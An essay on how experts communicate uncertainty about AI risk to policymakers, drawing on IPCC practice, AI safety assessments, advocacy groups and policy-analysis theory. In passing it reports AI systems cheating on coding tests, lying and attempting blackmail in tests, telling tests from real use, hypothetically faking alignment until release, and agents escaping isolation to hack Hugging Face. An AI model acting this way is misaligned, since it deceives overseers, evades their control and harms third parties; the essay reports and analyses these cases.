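The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understand the terms as the panel defines them. In their study, *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), they showed volunteers sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. The volunteers gave probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, reading "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely, even when they could consult the panel's conversion table. Their answers also varied with what they already believed about climate change.

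Volunteers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu's team repeated the comparison with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and found the same pattern across 17 languages.

If a panel writes that a safeguard will "very likely" fail and a minister takes this to mean 65%, she leaves a 35% chance that the safeguard holds, when the panel meant 10% at most. If the panel writes "very unlikely" instead, she would overestimate the risk. Printing numerical ranges beside these terms would reduce both errors with little effort, although Budescu measured only how people read the sentences, not what they would have decided.

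### The International AI Safety Report

AI has had something like an IPCC report since January 2025. The governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for an international scientific assessment of advanced AI, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired both editions. The second, the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts and recommended no policies. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated reviewers, but the writers had full discretion over the text.

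The International AI Safety Report says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. For example, if a law had required models to pass a particular safety test before release, models might now recognise that test and behave differently during it.

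Bengio and colleagues distinguish risks backed by solid evidence, such as harms from AI-generated media, from those that rest on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. But their introduction doesn't define a likelihood scale or confidence ratings like the climate panel's. They write in their summary that AI will "likely" automate many kinds of mental work and that manipulation "may" increase, so readers have to guess what probabilities these words mean. The edition does contain numerical forecasts, prepared with the Forecasting Research Institute.

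A confidence rating might have improved the summary's treatment of loss of control, which covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The writers state without qualification that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". In the next sentence they report that models increasingly tell tests from real use, which "could allow dangerous capabilities to go undetected before deployment". The second statement is a reason to be less sure of the first, and the writers would have had to decide how much less sure if they had needed to grade their confidence.

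That paragraph also omits how experts divide on future systems, although the summary's paragraph on jobs reports that economists disagree. The first edition was clearer. Its summary reported broad agreement that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control. Over the next several years, some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. With that description, a legislator can invite someone from each group and ask what would change their minds.

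The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) also acknowledges that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The 2026 introduction says only that they "differ on some points". They may have come to agree more, but readers can't tell from the milder wording what changed.

Both editions also had to deal with how fast the field moves. Writing on the first ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in January, OpenAI announced results from a model called o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts had thought out of reach. Bengio said in a signed note at the front that he had been one of those experts, and told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written. The note was a sensible solution because one person can correct the record in a week, while a hundred contributors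 would need months to agree on a revision.

### The UN panel

The United Nations now has its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members from every region and a wider remit. Its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven domains, including agriculture, human rights and child safety as well as security. The first comprehensive assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*.

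The UN panel describes the evidence dilemma differently. According to the press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), policymakers need evidence, but by the time it is clear "it may be too late to act on it". The release does not mention the danger of acting too early, which turns the dilemma into an argument for speed. Secretary-General António Guterres drew that conclusion at the launch, telling governments "do not wait", as dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports. He may well be right, but readers who want the panel's scientific findings have to separate them from his political advice.

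The co-chairs' remarks cause a similar difficulty. Bengio, one of the co-chairs, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were 0.1% or 50%. In Lohn's terms, it puts the Plausibility of catastrophe above zero but doesn't indicate how much evidence there is for it. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, called the risks "too high", which is a judgement about what people should accept. dpa-AFX's headline presented "too high" as a warning from the study.

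dpa-AFX reports that the panel also warned of a lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. This warning is more useful to a board, because the board can ask a developer which methods it uses and what evidence shows that they work.

### Whether agreed text says too little

Critics worry that joint assessments will drift towards the weakest claim that all the contributors accept. In 2007, for example, the climate panel projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. Scientists had seen some polar glaciers speeding up but had no agreed way of projecting this, so the range left out any further acceleration. The panel said so beside the figures, but someone who read only the figures would still have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case. By 2013 the panel could include some of the omitted ice loss, and its range rose to between 26 and 82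 centimetres. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), argue that scientists' norms of restraint lead them to err "on the side of least drama".

The AI assessments have the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues write that between now and 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Almost any outcome would fit this forecast. People with very different expectations can accept it, and the writing group included both Sayash Kapoor, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable for policy, and Tom Davidson, who studies how AI progress might suddenly speed up.

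Defenders of a joint assessment can reply that the problem comes from asking everyone to accept a single sentence. A panel can report the disagreement instead, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has learned to do. In 2021 it gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 if emissions are very high. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres "cannot be ruled out" because the behaviour of ice sheets is so uncertain. Policymakers could then plan for the likely range and decide separately how much to spend on the worst case. An AI panel could do something similar by asking each contributor for a probability and publishing all the answers without names.

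That would be easier for the International AI Safety Report than for the climate panel, because governments don't approve the report's wording. The 2026 edition moved in this direction by adding four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, but a legislator would learn more if she knew how many of the hundred experts expected each one.

### Whether asking for evidence becomes a reason to wait

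In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise a different objection. They value evidence, but argue that a government which demands too much of it before acting will systematically neglect some risks. Researchers find it easier to study harms that have already happened and are simple to measure, and companies choose what to disclose. Unprecedented harms that arise inside a company will therefore be the least documented. They also point out that industries, including tobacco and fossil fuels, have long called for more evidence to delay regulation.

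Stephen Casper, who makes this criticism, knows the process well because he helped write both editions of the International AI Safety Report. His criticism applies to any joint assessment that marks a risk as "low confidence". A minister who wants to do nothing can quote the label as evidence that the danger is small, even though it only describes how little the experts know.

Casper and his colleagues want the first regulations to produce evidence, and don't conclude that governments should rely on it less. They list fifteen aims for such rules, including incident reporting, independent assessment and protection for whistleblowers. This approach removes much of the evidence dilemma, at least for a first step, because how fast evidence arrives depends partly on what the law requires companies to reveal. Knowing little about a risk is a reason for a government to delay an expensive ban, but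 it strengthens the case for a reporting rule. A joint assessment can help by stating which missing facts would change its conclusions and who has those facts.

### A paper on an "intelligence explosion"

People who find joint assessments too cautious can publish with others who share their view. On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper is about AI systems that take over the work of improving AI, and it defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that would compress years of progress into months or less. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, notes that the researchers wrote in a personal capacity.

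The paper has more famous names than most assessments, but nobody chose its authors to represent the range of opinion. In *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, Jucan (2026) presented it as a warning from two of the "godfathers" of modern AI. Yann LeCun, the third researcher usually given that name, is not an author. The paper is also not independent of the assessments. Seven of its 22 authors had a formal role in at least one edition of the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. A legislator who hears similar warnings from all three sources should count them as fewer than three independent warnings.

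Chan and colleagues also use evidence that emerged after the February assessment. They describe the July incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Their central claim is that "preliminary evidence" suggests an intelligence explosion is possible, and the argument depends on a simple model. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Software improves at the rate dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so E grows in step with A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the ratio λ/β, which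 the paper calls "r", is above 1.

Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality would then take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the first nine would take about 17 months in total. Progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

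The uncertainty is much larger than these figures suggest. An endnote gives the 90% intervals for r in the three areas as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two extend well below 1. If r were 0.73 and β stayed at 1.01, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take about eight years. Chan and colleagues also say that past growth in computing power may have made r look too high, though other omissions may have made it look too low. They judge the evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the process to be "mixed", and have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow it.

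They are specific about the weak points, much as an IPCC confidence rating requires, but they give no probability for the explosion itself. All 22 put their names to the word "could", but they may have had very different odds in mind, as Kent's colleagues did when they agreed on "serious possibility".

Journalists then had to put the uncertainty into their own words. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) wrote for Axios that the authors call an intelligence explosion "far from certain". The phrase isn't in the paper, though it fairly describes the authors' caveats. Earlier in the article, Olson reports them as saying that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, but they wrote only that this could happen, so a reader could take away either version.

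Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reported to Brazilian readers that the intelligence explosion had not begun but that the newest systems were probably nearing the "turning point". That sounds like the moment when the explosion starts, but the paper's word is "threshold", meaning the point at which AI systems can keep progress accelerating without more human labour or computing power. According to another of the paper's endnotes, reaching the threshold is necessary for an intelligence explosion, but that doesn't make it sufficient.

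Other caveats disappeared in South Korean coverage. The paper reports that "some tentative extrapolations" have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028, and Stan kept the word "tentative". 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, instead wrote that the researchers themselves believed AI could automate most such projects within two years. The headline of 최 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망*, says roughly that an intelligence explosion means the end of humanity. In the paper, an explosion could lead to a loss of control, which could, "at the extreme", lead to extinction. The article itself keeps both the "could" and the "extreme".

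Numerical probabilities might have been easier to translate, since "30%" means the same in Portuguese and Korean. But the 22 authors would have had to agree on a number first or publish the range of their estimates.

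## The case for stating a conclusion plainly

A specialist who speaks only for herself doesn't need wording that 21 co-authors will sign. Some people think that if she has concluded that AI will probably kill everyone, or that it almost certainly won't, she should tell a legislator exactly that.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has made it a policy to state its conclusions plainly. It now puts policy and communications ahead of technical research, and aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI reports that several people advised it to be more diplomatic, stay within the range of respectable opinion and hoard "status and credibility points". It declined, and describes its approach as "simply telling the truth as we know it".

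MIRI's reasons are partly tactical. Many organisations already take the diplomatic route, and MIRI claims that many of their staff privately agree with MIRI but publish something milder. It also thinks audiences know when someone is manipulating them. Most importantly, it wants measures so drastic that legislators will pass them only if they understand why, and it expects anything less to be weakened in political bargaining. That last reason doesn't apply to everyone, since an adviser who wants a rule on incident reporting can get it without persuading anybody that extinction is likely. But she still has a duty not to mislead the people she advises, including about how worried she is.

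### How listeners hear a softened warning

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, MIRI's president, Soares (2025), argues that when speakers mention extinction as though it were shameful to believe in it, their listeners tend to treat it that way too. He recalls a dinner where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing anyone said was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that", and talked about superintelligence wiping everyone out, possibly starting within three years.

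Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to name the threat of extinction and propose rules strong enough to address it. The legislature passed a weakened version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. One drafter concluded that an even milder bill might have survived, but Soares concluded that the mildness had obscured the threat, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance still discussed AI regulation as a burden on a promising industry. An official who hears that a technology may kill everyone, and is then asked for an annual report, may reasonably doubt that the warning is sincere.

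Soares concedes that the episode fits both readings and so isn't evidence for one over the other. In the comments under the essay, he recalls thinking that his version of the bill would have been less likely to pass but better for the public debate, though he warns that this memory could be hindsight. One commenter asks who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger. It's a fair question, since AI companies and investors were already lobbying against the weak version.

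He has some newer evidence from the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it in public. The endorsements show that a blunt message can win respect outside the field, but not that it persuades legislators. AI had also become much more capable by 2025, which may have made any warning easier to believe.

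### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a campaign group, has better evidence, because it asks legislators to sign a statement. The UK version uses the word "extinction", and the first parliamentary staff and MPs to see it predicted that nobody would sign. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that about one in three of the lawmakers the group had met by May 2025 had signed. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) reports over 100 signatories by February 2026, after its author had given 140 introductory briefings. The group has since expanded abroad, and ControlAI (2026) reports having briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026.

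So the staff were wrong about the word. But the statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation. An MP who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could sign it comfortably, because signing doesn't require predicting extinction. ControlAI also didn't try a softer statement on a similar group of MPs, so nobody knows whether the strong wording gained or lost signatures. García Martínez credits other causes too, including deepfake scandals, emails from constituents and, once 40 or 50 had signed, introductions from one parliamentarian to another.

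Her method is also less blunt than the statement suggests. She advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener will ask "How so?" and a campaigner has little authority to answer. Instead, she shows the list of experts and executives who signed the 2023 declaration on extinction risk, and explains the technical problem once the parliamentarian wants to know what worries the signatories. These conversations can reveal beliefs that a vaguer warning would not. One parliamentarian told her that if a company's system posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it, because "that is what boards are for". She suggests responding by asking whether boards always work perfectly.

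García Martínez puts "competence over confidence". She wants advisers to say how certain they are of each claim and to admit when a question falls outside their expertise, because in Parliament confidence is "cheap and often suspect". But in the same article she states flatly that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably", which many alignment researchers dispute, without saying how sure she is.

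The campaign has had some effect beyond signatures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an amendment on catastrophic AI risk that 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored in March 2026. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment when the assessment was published.

### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke about the book at Harvard, and he and the physicist Greg Kestin surveyed the audience before and after. The event, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), consisted of a talk of about 13 minutes, a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Kestin and Soares asked attendees to estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming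 that companies proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. That makes the change sound larger than it was, because with such wide bands the median can jump 20 points when a few people near the middle change their answers. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

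The shifts depended heavily on how much people already knew about the subject, by their own account:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The groups started with similar estimates, so the event created the gap between newcomers and experts. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from two people, too few to conclude that the event made experts less worried.

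Newcomers also became surer of their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Across the audience, people whose estimates rose tended to gain confidence too, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people were updating their beliefs in response to what they heard. That may be right, since learning an argument can justify more confidence. But a persuasive speaker on the other side might have lowered people's estimates and also made them more confident. The newcomers had spent an hour hearing mainly one side from an accomplished advocate, and the people who already knew the arguments changed their views much less.

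The audience was also unusual. People chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey (which asked a similar question but didn't tell respondents to assume that companies proceed unimpeded). Some may have raised their answers because they felt the speaker expected it, although their answers were anonymous. The speaker also co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. The biggest gap for the question of how to speak is that nobody heard a more hedged version of the talk, so the study can't show whether plain speaking made the difference.

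### Confident reassurance

Specialists who think the danger is manageable should say so, just as pessimists should say what they believe. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, did so in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), where he writes that the problem "increasingly looks solvable" and that he has never been more optimistic about it.

He had been nervous earlier in 2025, when models trained heavily by rewarding success were cheating on coding tests, lying and attempting blackmail in test scenarios. His optimism rests mainly on automated audits, in which one AI model puts the model under test in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. Another model then grades the result. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was much better aligned than Opus 4, from May. Fairly simple additions to training had also cut one family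 of misbehaviour, including the blackmail, to "essentially 0".

Leike calls the audits "very imperfect". He says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models do. Nobody knows how to align a system so capable that people can't follow what it does. His plan is to build a model that is about as good as a human at alignment research, check its work, and have it solve the harder problem.

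Two months earlier, his colleague Evan Hubinger had taken a gloomier view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger agrees that most current models are "pretty well aligned", but thinks this shows little about how hard the rest of the problem will be. The misbehaviour so far has been easy to spot, often because the model wrote its reasoning down. He worries most about training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, as an AI chief executive would. Power is useful for almost any goal (an idea known as instrumental convergence), so this training could reward a model for seeking it. A model that had picked up the wrong goal would then have a reason to behave well until its release.

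At the start of 2024, Hubinger put the chance that this route would be catastrophic at 20–25%. In November 2025 he still considered it the most worrying route, and thought developers had barely begun to train models that way. In another route, a model would become misaligned just from learning to predict text. He had cut his estimate for that one from 5–10% to 1–5%, because models had grown a great deal without it happening. He states his conclusion firmly and shows which parts of it he has revised in response to evidence.

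Hubinger also supports the plan to automate alignment research, but he objects that the automated researcher would itself have to be aligned, possibly before anyone has solved the hard problems, and that a race between companies might leave it too little time. A reader commenting under Leike's post adds that copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so they wouldn't correct each other as rival research groups do.

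The two researchers therefore agree that alignment is unsolved, but differ on how much we can infer about later models from the good behaviour of today's. Leike is open about this, but a director who hears only "increasingly looks solvable" could miss it. Six months after his post, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. Those agents probably ran on newer models than the ones he discussed, so the incident doesn't refute his account of 2025, but it is a good reason to check when any reassurance was made.

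This kind of optimism also depends on what people do next. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Leike's own warning that "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn’t mean it’s solved". It also cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that political will for international coordination and heavy spending on safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. A minister who hears that the problem is solvable and cuts the safety budget in response may make the forecast wrong.

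### Speaking plainly without claiming certainty

The usual objection to blunt warnings is that certainty is easy to attack. Someone can reject the claim that everyone will die by describing one plausible way people survive, without showing that the danger is small. If an adviser predicts catastrophe by a certain year and it doesn't happen, officials may ignore her next warning, even if it is right. If she shares a panel with an equally certain optimist, the audience may learn only that experts disagree.

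Another commenter on Soares's essay points out that if you treat a disputed belief as obvious, listeners wonder whether you think they're idiots or whether you're an ideologue. They also find it harder to say that the belief isn't obvious to them and to ask why you hold it.

Soares accepts that sounding overconfident can cause a backlash, but argues that softening the message also damages credibility. An adviser who talks only about bioweapons this year and announces next year that everyone is going to die will have to explain why she didn't mention it before. MIRI expects some officials to discount it or stop inviting it in the short term, and hopes that its reputation for candour will be worth more in the end. A member of its communications team writes in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, "Respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not". But candour protects only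 a reputation for honesty. Officials also want advisers who turn out to be right, and MIRI's forecast makes a very strong claim.

Much of this objection is to certainty, which Soares doesn't ask for. By courage he means saying what you think the real problem is, and he says you can do this while telling a senator "you don't have to agree with me" and offering your "best understanding of the evidence". In one of his examples of cowardice, a speaker who believes the danger is substantial begins a sentence with "Even if you think the chance of it happening is very small". This is cowardly because she uses someone else's estimate to avoid giving her own.

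The same test works for people with very different estimates, including optimists. These examples are invented:

| What the specialist believes | Too soft | Plain | Too certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 90% chance of catastrophe if companies carry on | "There are some tail risks to manage." | "I expect this to kill us, and I think the companies should stop." | "It will kill us, and no serious person doubts it." |
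| A 25% chance | "Experts disagree, and we need more research." | "I think there's a one in four chance of catastrophe, which is far too high." | "We're heading for certain disaster." |
| A 1% chance | "We take all these concerns seriously." | "I think a catastrophe is very unlikely, about 1%, and this bill would do more harm than good." | "There's nothing to worry about." |

Soares thinks that arguments between people at 25% and people at 90% lead advisers to give officials "a bunch of wishy-washy uncertainty", when both groups could confidently say that the race to superintelligence is reckless and ought to stop. A commenter at 25% replied that the two groups don't agree on that, because at 25% a campaign to stop AI would make many possible futures much worse. The commenter therefore can't honestly call for a stop without specifying what kind, and drew a comparison with Iranian leftists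 who were confident that the Shah's regime had to end but had too little say in what replaced it.

The commenter has a point, because whether a halt is wise depends on more than the size of the danger. Someone who puts the risk at 25% can still say plainly that it is unacceptable. If she supports some kinds of halt and opposes others, she has to say that plainly too, even though the sentence will be longer and less memorable.

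## The case for showing premises before conclusions

A legislator may be unable to judge a specialist's conclusion, however plainly it is stated, without knowing its premises. Suppose one adviser wants governments to halt frontier AI development, and another thinks a halt is unnecessary because AI systems will soon do the alignment research themselves. The halt makes sense only if governments can enforce it, and the other plan requires that people can tell whether the AI systems' results are right. If neither adviser mentions these premises, the legislator may back a plan that depends on one she would have rejected.

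A *premise* is a claim that a conclusion depends on, whether or not anyone states it. Specialists often leave premises out because their colleagues all accept them, and confident wording makes the omission hard to notice. For example, the word "will" in "AI systems will do the alignment research" covers several claims, some much better supported than others. Some people therefore think advisers should give the premises before the recommendation, so that a decision-maker who rejects a premise can see how the recommendation changes.

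### Manski's rule

The economist Charles Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, describes research with the formula assumptions + data → conclusions. With the same data, stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions, and an analyst who assumes enough can be certain of almost anything. But stronger assumptions also make the conclusions less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

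A developer can draw different conclusions from the same test results, depending on what it assumes. With no further assumptions, it can conclude only how the model behaved in tests. If it assumes that the model behaves the same way when it detects no test, it can also conclude how the model behaves when customers use it. If it assumes as well that the next model will resemble this one, it can forecast the behaviour of a system that doesn't exist yet.

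Manski uses the term *incredible certitude* for exact conclusions that rest on assumptions too weak to support them, and he distinguishes six kinds.

A *conventional certitude* is a prediction that people generally accept as true, though it may be false. In March 2010 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) told Congress that a set of health care reforms would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Its 25-page letter expressed no uncertainty about that figure, and newspapers largely reported it as fact. The CBO's estimate for the following decade was only a "broad range", because people's health, insurance and medical care might change in unpredictable ways. Manski points out that some of those changes could have begun soon after the law passed.

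*Dueling certitudes* are exact predictions that contradict each other. In the 1990s, analysts at RAND estimated that cutting American cocaine use by 1% through action in the source countries would cost $783 million. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses estimated that interdiction there would achieve the same cut for a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The director of the White House drug office cited the RAND study to argue for spending on treatment, and a congressional subcommittee chairman cited the other study to argue for interdiction. A National Research Council committee chaired by Manski later found that neither study was a sound basis for policy.

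*Conflating science and advocacy* means choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion one already holds. Manski's example is Milton Friedman's 1955 case for school vouchers. Friedman raised several arguments for government-run schools and, without citing evidence, answered that it was "by no means clear" they were valid. This left defenders of public schools to prove their case, when he could equally have asked supporters of vouchers to prove theirs. People shift the burden of proof in the same way when they oppose an AI rule because nobody has proved the systems dangerous, or support a ban because nobody has proved them safe.

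*Wishful extrapolation* is applying a finding to new circumstances without good reason to think it still holds. American regulators approve drugs based on trials with volunteers, who may differ from ordinary patients. Even the longest trials typically run for two or three years, so researchers may measure cholesterol instead of heart attacks, the outcome that matters.

*Illogical certitude* comes from an error in reasoning. For example, some researchers have argued that social policy can do little about differences in intelligence if they are largely genetic. The economist Arthur Goldberger replied that, by the same reasoning, a commission on handing out eyeglasses would be pointless if poor eyesight were genetic, even though glasses work whatever the cause.

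*Media overreach* is premature or exaggerated reporting. In July 2010 the *New York Times* ran "The Case for $320,000 Kindergarten Teachers" on its front page. The public could see the study behind it only as conference slides, which had too little detail for anyone to check the $320,000 figure.

Analysts have reasons to sound certain. In a story that Manski calls "perhaps apocryphal", an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a range and gets the reply "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski doubts that officials are unable to handle ranges, since most ordinary people can make sensible probabilistic predictions when asked in a survey. The British government already requires departments to give lower and upper bounds for the costs and benefits of a bill. Manski concedes that available data can't refute the claim that some policymakers make better decisions with false precision.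 In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), he concludes that false precision has some appeal in limited contexts at most.

His alternative is to start with assumptions that nearly everyone accepts, add stronger ones in turn, and report how the conclusion changes. He and Daniel Nagin did this with records of young offenders in Utah, some sent to residential facilities and some treated outside them. Without assumptions about how judges had chosen, the data supported only weak conclusions about reoffending. If judges had picked whichever sentence made each offender least likely to reoffend, the results suggested that confining everyone would lead to more crime than confining no one. If they had confined only the offenders they considered high-risk, the results suggested the opposite. A legislator who reads both results knows to ask how Utah's judges actually choose sentences.

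### Advice of the form "if this, then that"

Andy Stirling, a science-policy researcher at the University of Sussex, would extend this approach to expert committees. In *Keep it complex* (2010), he recalls that committees setting standards for toxic substances spent hours negotiating a single interpretation of evidence that supported several. He thinks they should have kept the interpretations separate and recorded the reasons for each. He wants advice to be *plural*, covering the reasonable alternatives, and *conditional*, stating the assumptions that would lead to each one.

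Stirling supports this with 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave very narrow ranges of uncertainty or none, but their results differed from one another by many orders of magnitude. A minister could have found a respectable study to support almost any ranking of coal, nuclear and wind. Showing her only one study would have hidden the choice of assumptions that produced its ranking.

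Officials may resist such advice on a minister's behalf. In 1999 Stirling and his colleagues mapped how leading British science advisers ranked the options on genetically modified crops, and how the rankings depended on each adviser's framing of the question. A series of civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use". When he finally presented them to the minister, Mo Mowlam, she welcomed having the alternatives laid out. This is one anecdote from the person who designed the method, but it suggests that advisers should ask a decision-maker what she can use before simplifying on her behalf.

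Conditional advice has a weakness that Stirling doesn't fully solve. If a document sets out an optimistic and a pessimistic case side by side, readers may think the two are equally well supported. Stirling asks for a "measured array" of views, but someone still has to judge how well supported each view is. An adviser can say which premises she finds most credible, provided she keeps that judgement separate from the conclusions that follow from each.

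### How Stern and Nordhaus reached opposite answers

A dispute between two economists over the cost of climate change shows how much a conclusion can depend on a few premises. In autumn 2006 the British government published a review by Nicholas Stern that called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. It estimated that unchecked climate change would be equivalent to losing at least 5% of the world's output every year, "now and forever", and perhaps 20% or more.

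Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that earlier models with the same basic data and structure had recommended modest emissions cuts at first and steeper ones later. In one of the Stern Review's more severe scenarios, average losses were below 1% of output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200. Nordhaus found that its estimate of today's loss appeared to be zero. The review averaged losses over the indefinite future and gave distant losses nearly full weight.

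How much weight they get depends on the *discount rate*. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) explains this with a loan. If money earns 3% a year, £103 next year is worth £100 today. Over a century, small differences in the rate compound into enormous ones. Economists often calculate the rate with a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

- r is the discount rate, the speed at which the present value of a future dollar falls for each year of delay.
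- δ (delta) is the rate at which later people's welfare counts for less simply because they live later.
- g is the growth rate of consumption per person.
- η (eta) describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

People in the future will probably be richer, so ηg is a reason to discount even if everyone's welfare counts equally. Stern's values were about 0.1% for δ, 1 for η and 1.3% for g, for a discount rate r of 1.4%. Nordhaus's model from the following year used about 1.5%, 2 and 2%, for a rate of 5.5%. With continuous compounding, damage of $1,000 a century from now is worth $1,000 × e^(−100r) today, which is about $247 at Stern's rate and $4 at Nordhaus's.

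The last two rows of this table exchange the growth rates, to separate the forecast from the other two choices.

| Choice of δ and η | Growth (g) | Discount rate (r) | Present value of $1,000 in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | Stern | 1.4% | $247 |
| Nordhaus | Nordhaus | 5.5% | $4 |
| Stern | Nordhaus | 2.1% | $122 |
| Nordhaus | Stern | 4.1% | $17 |

Stern's figure roughly halves if we adopt only Nordhaus's growth forecast, and falls to about a fifteenth if we adopt only his δ and η. Most of the gap therefore comes from δ and η, which express how much the welfare of future people matters and how much a dollar matters to people richer than we are. The welfare of someone living a century from now counts about 90% as much as ours with a δ of 0.1%, and about 22% as much with a δ of 1.5%.

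Stern defends his δ by arguing that a person's date of birth is no reason to care less about her. On this view, the only good reason to discount her welfare is that humanity might not survive to her time. A rate of 0.1% a year implies an almost 10% chance that humanity won't survive the century. Nordhaus calls the review's justification for the number vague.

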